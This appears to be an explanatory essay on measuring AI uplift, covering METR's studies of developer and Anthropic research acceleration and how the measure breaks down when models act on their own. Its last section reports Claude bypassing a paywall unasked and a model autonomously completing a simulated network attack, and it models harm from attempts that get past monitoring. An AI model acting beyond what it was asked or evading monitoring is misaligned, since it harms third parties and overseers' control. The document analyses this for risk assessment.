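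### Uplift as a faster researcher

In AI research, uplift usually goes to employees doing legitimate work. The concern is that faster research will bring dangerous abilities sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, defines researcher uplift as the factor by which a researcher's total effective output increases. This differs from the speed-up of a company's overall progress, which also depends on its computing power.

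In a survey on the use of AI tools, METR (2026) also separated "speed" from "value". An employee who uses AI to make twenty charts in the time one used to take has gained a lot of speed, but the company gains little value if it needed only one.

The best-known early experiment found negative uplift. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI use on each task. The programmers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards still believed it had cut their time by 20 percent.

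The result applies to models from the first half of 2025 and is now out of date. METR began a second experiment that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced task time by 18 percent for those ten, with an interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. The estimate for the new recruits was a 4 percent reduction.

METR considered even these figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. Suppose AI saves a developer no time on five tasks and 18 hours on each of five others. If the developer submits only the first five, the experiment will show no uplift. Researchers can still form a control group without AI in principle, but the people and tasks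 that would show the largest effect are the least likely to be in it.

By late 2026 METR was studying a whole company instead of single tasks. Its staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

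METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

If AI doubles a company's progress, it must speed up the researchers by much more than two, since they also need computing power to test their ideas. A simple model that both Kwa and Tadepalli take from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt is

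progress in methods = (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

The table shows what it implies when labour or computing power rises above the level it would otherwise have reached.

| Research labour | Research computing power | Speed of progress in methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | unchanged | 1.5 times |
| 3.5 times | unchanged | 2 times |
| 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | unchanged | 3.5 times |

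Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used similar reasoning to estimate that Anthropic's researchers were getting perhaps a tenfold uplift. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra treats labour and computing power as equally important, so labour would have to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. New discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, so the figure might now be about ten.

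Anthropic staff informally reported an uplift of about twelve, which fits. But the programmers METR studied were wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower, and METR (2026) had earlier judged that a survey of Anthropic's staff was little evidence about the overall risk.

The second and third rows of the table show why the cause of the acceleration is disputed. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Allowing for this extra computing power reduces the share of the acceleration due to AI to less than half. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute had not caused the acceleration, but computing power for experiments is a separate quantity. Epoch AI had the same difficulty with the software flaws,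 where a better tool and a bigger budget arrived together. The share due to AI also depends on the baseline, since computing power that Anthropic bought because AI had made its researchers faster is arguably an effect of AI too.

### Whether research judgement is tacit knowledge

A researcher has to choose which experiments to run, notice when a result looks wrong and decide when to give up on an idea. People learn much of this judgement from practice and from colleagues. It resembles the judgement of the nuclear weapons designers, who took about five years to become useful. If AI can't acquire research judgement, that could keep it from taking over the rest of the work.

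Some evidence supports this. Kwa quotes Anthropic's April 2026 statement that its acceleration was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". According to Bot Mutiny, METR found in November that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon. METR's estimate of doubled progress also concerns well-specified tasks, where someone has already decided the goal.

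Developers in the 2025 trial reported that AI failed to use important "tacit knowledge or context", meaning the unwritten background of a particular software project. Becker and colleagues listed this failure among the likely causes of the slowdown. Much of that background is what Collins calls relational knowledge, which a developer could write down for the model, so the finding is weak evidence that research depends on knowledge nobody can put into words.

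Kwa argues against a strict bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, and that each project needs a fixed amount of both. Even if coding became instantaneous, they would have only twice as much time for everything else, so they could complete at most twice as many projects and would need at most twice as much code. The eightfold increase contradicts the assumption that each project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work.

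An eightfold rise in code could exist alongside a strict limit on judgement if the extra code was not needed. Kwa accepts that AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and that people may produce code of little use because producing it has become so easy. Kwa still thinks an uplift of less than 2x is unlikely, and estimates about 2.5x from coding tools alone.

METR's finding that progress had doubled is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on counting code. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the finding rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, though a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic's redactions included details of METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

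So the need for human judgement seems to have slowed full automation without preventing a large speed-up, because AI can do the work around a decision while a person still makes it. If a tenth of a researcher's work on every project has to stay at human speed, AI can make that researcher at most ten times as productive.

None of this evidence settles whether this judgement is tacit. A decision about a large training run may take months and a lot of money to prove right or wrong, so models may lack examples to learn from. That would make the judgement hard to automate even if experts could explain it perfectly. If it is tacit, models may still learn it from enough examples, as they seem to have done with the virology pictures. A useful test would give a model everything a research team has written about its past decisions, then compare its choice of experiments with those of new and senior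 staff.

### When no person is being helped

Comparing how people perform with and without a model becomes less informative as the model does more of the work. The table gives invented probabilities of breaking into a computer network.

| User | Without AI | With a model's advice | Model does the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 2% | 60% |
| Expert | 30% | 45% | 60% |

We can still calculate uplift in the last column (59.9 percentage points for the novice and 30 for the expert), but the 60 percent is now the model's own performance and doesn't depend on the user's skill. For the novice, uplift is nearly the same as the model's capability, because almost everything the novice can now do comes from the model. A trial with human participants would mainly test whether they could state the goal and get the model to accept it. Access to the model becomes more important than the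 user's skill, as happens with automated laboratories.

CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that Mythos autonomously found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed the entire attack on one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, while no other model had completed it. Ten attempts are too few to establish the success rate, but an attacker could keep trying unless early failures alerted someone.

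The definition fits even less well when a model does something nobody requested. According to Bot Mutiny, citing Axios, Anthropic confirmed that Claude had bypassed a paywall to get vote counts from the state of Georgia during an internal statistics project. Nobody had asked it to. The counts were aggregate figures, and Anthropic said Claude had not accessed any individual voter records.

Claude may well have given the project's staff some uplift in statistics. But it makes little sense to ask how much Claude raised their chance of bypassing the paywall, because as far as we know no human was trying to bypass it.

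Each part of the earlier calculation of expected harm then needs a replacement.

| When a person misuses a model | When a model acts unasked |
|---|---|
| Number of people who try | Number of times the model runs with an opportunity to do harm |
| Their intention | How often the model attempts the act without instruction |
| Chance of success without the tool | No direct equivalent, though a human employee or an older model in the same job can serve as a comparison |
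| Chance of success with the tool | The model's chance of succeeding despite monitoring and limits on its access |
| Harm from each success | The same |

With *R* runs, a chance *a* that the model attempts the act in any one run, a chance *s* that the attempt succeeds and an amount of harm *H* from each success,

expected harm = R × a × s × H

If a model attempts something harmful once in 100,000 runs, and one attempt in ten gets past the monitoring, it will succeed on average once in a million runs. A company that runs the model ten million times should therefore expect ten successes rather than one, even though the model is no more capable or likely to attempt harm in any given run. The successes may also come in clusters, because every copy of a model shares the same tendencies and one unusual situation could trigger harmful attempts by many copies at once.

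Tests of uplift don't measure *a*, the model's tendency to act unasked. To measure that, researchers have to observe the model's behaviour, which is harder if the act is rare or the model behaves differently when tested. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues listed the "novel risks from autonomous systems" separately from their two kinds of uplift. After a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face, METR investigated the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, rather than how much they had helped anyone.

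The idea of barriers needs less adjustment. A model acting alone still has to get through stages, and a company can make them harder by restricting the model's internet access, withholding passwords or requiring a person to approve certain actions. But the model now faces the barriers instead of a person, so a lack of manual skill, which may stop a novice at a laboratory bench, is no obstacle to a program on a computer network.

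Researcher uplift has a similar limit. If AI does more and more of the research, output per human researcher keeps rising, and the figure becomes meaningless once no researcher is involved. The pace of progress can still be measured, and Anthropic's policy already uses it. Cotra explains that the company's threshold for AI research is met when it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold of doubled progress, while Cotra read METR's findings as showing that the company already had.
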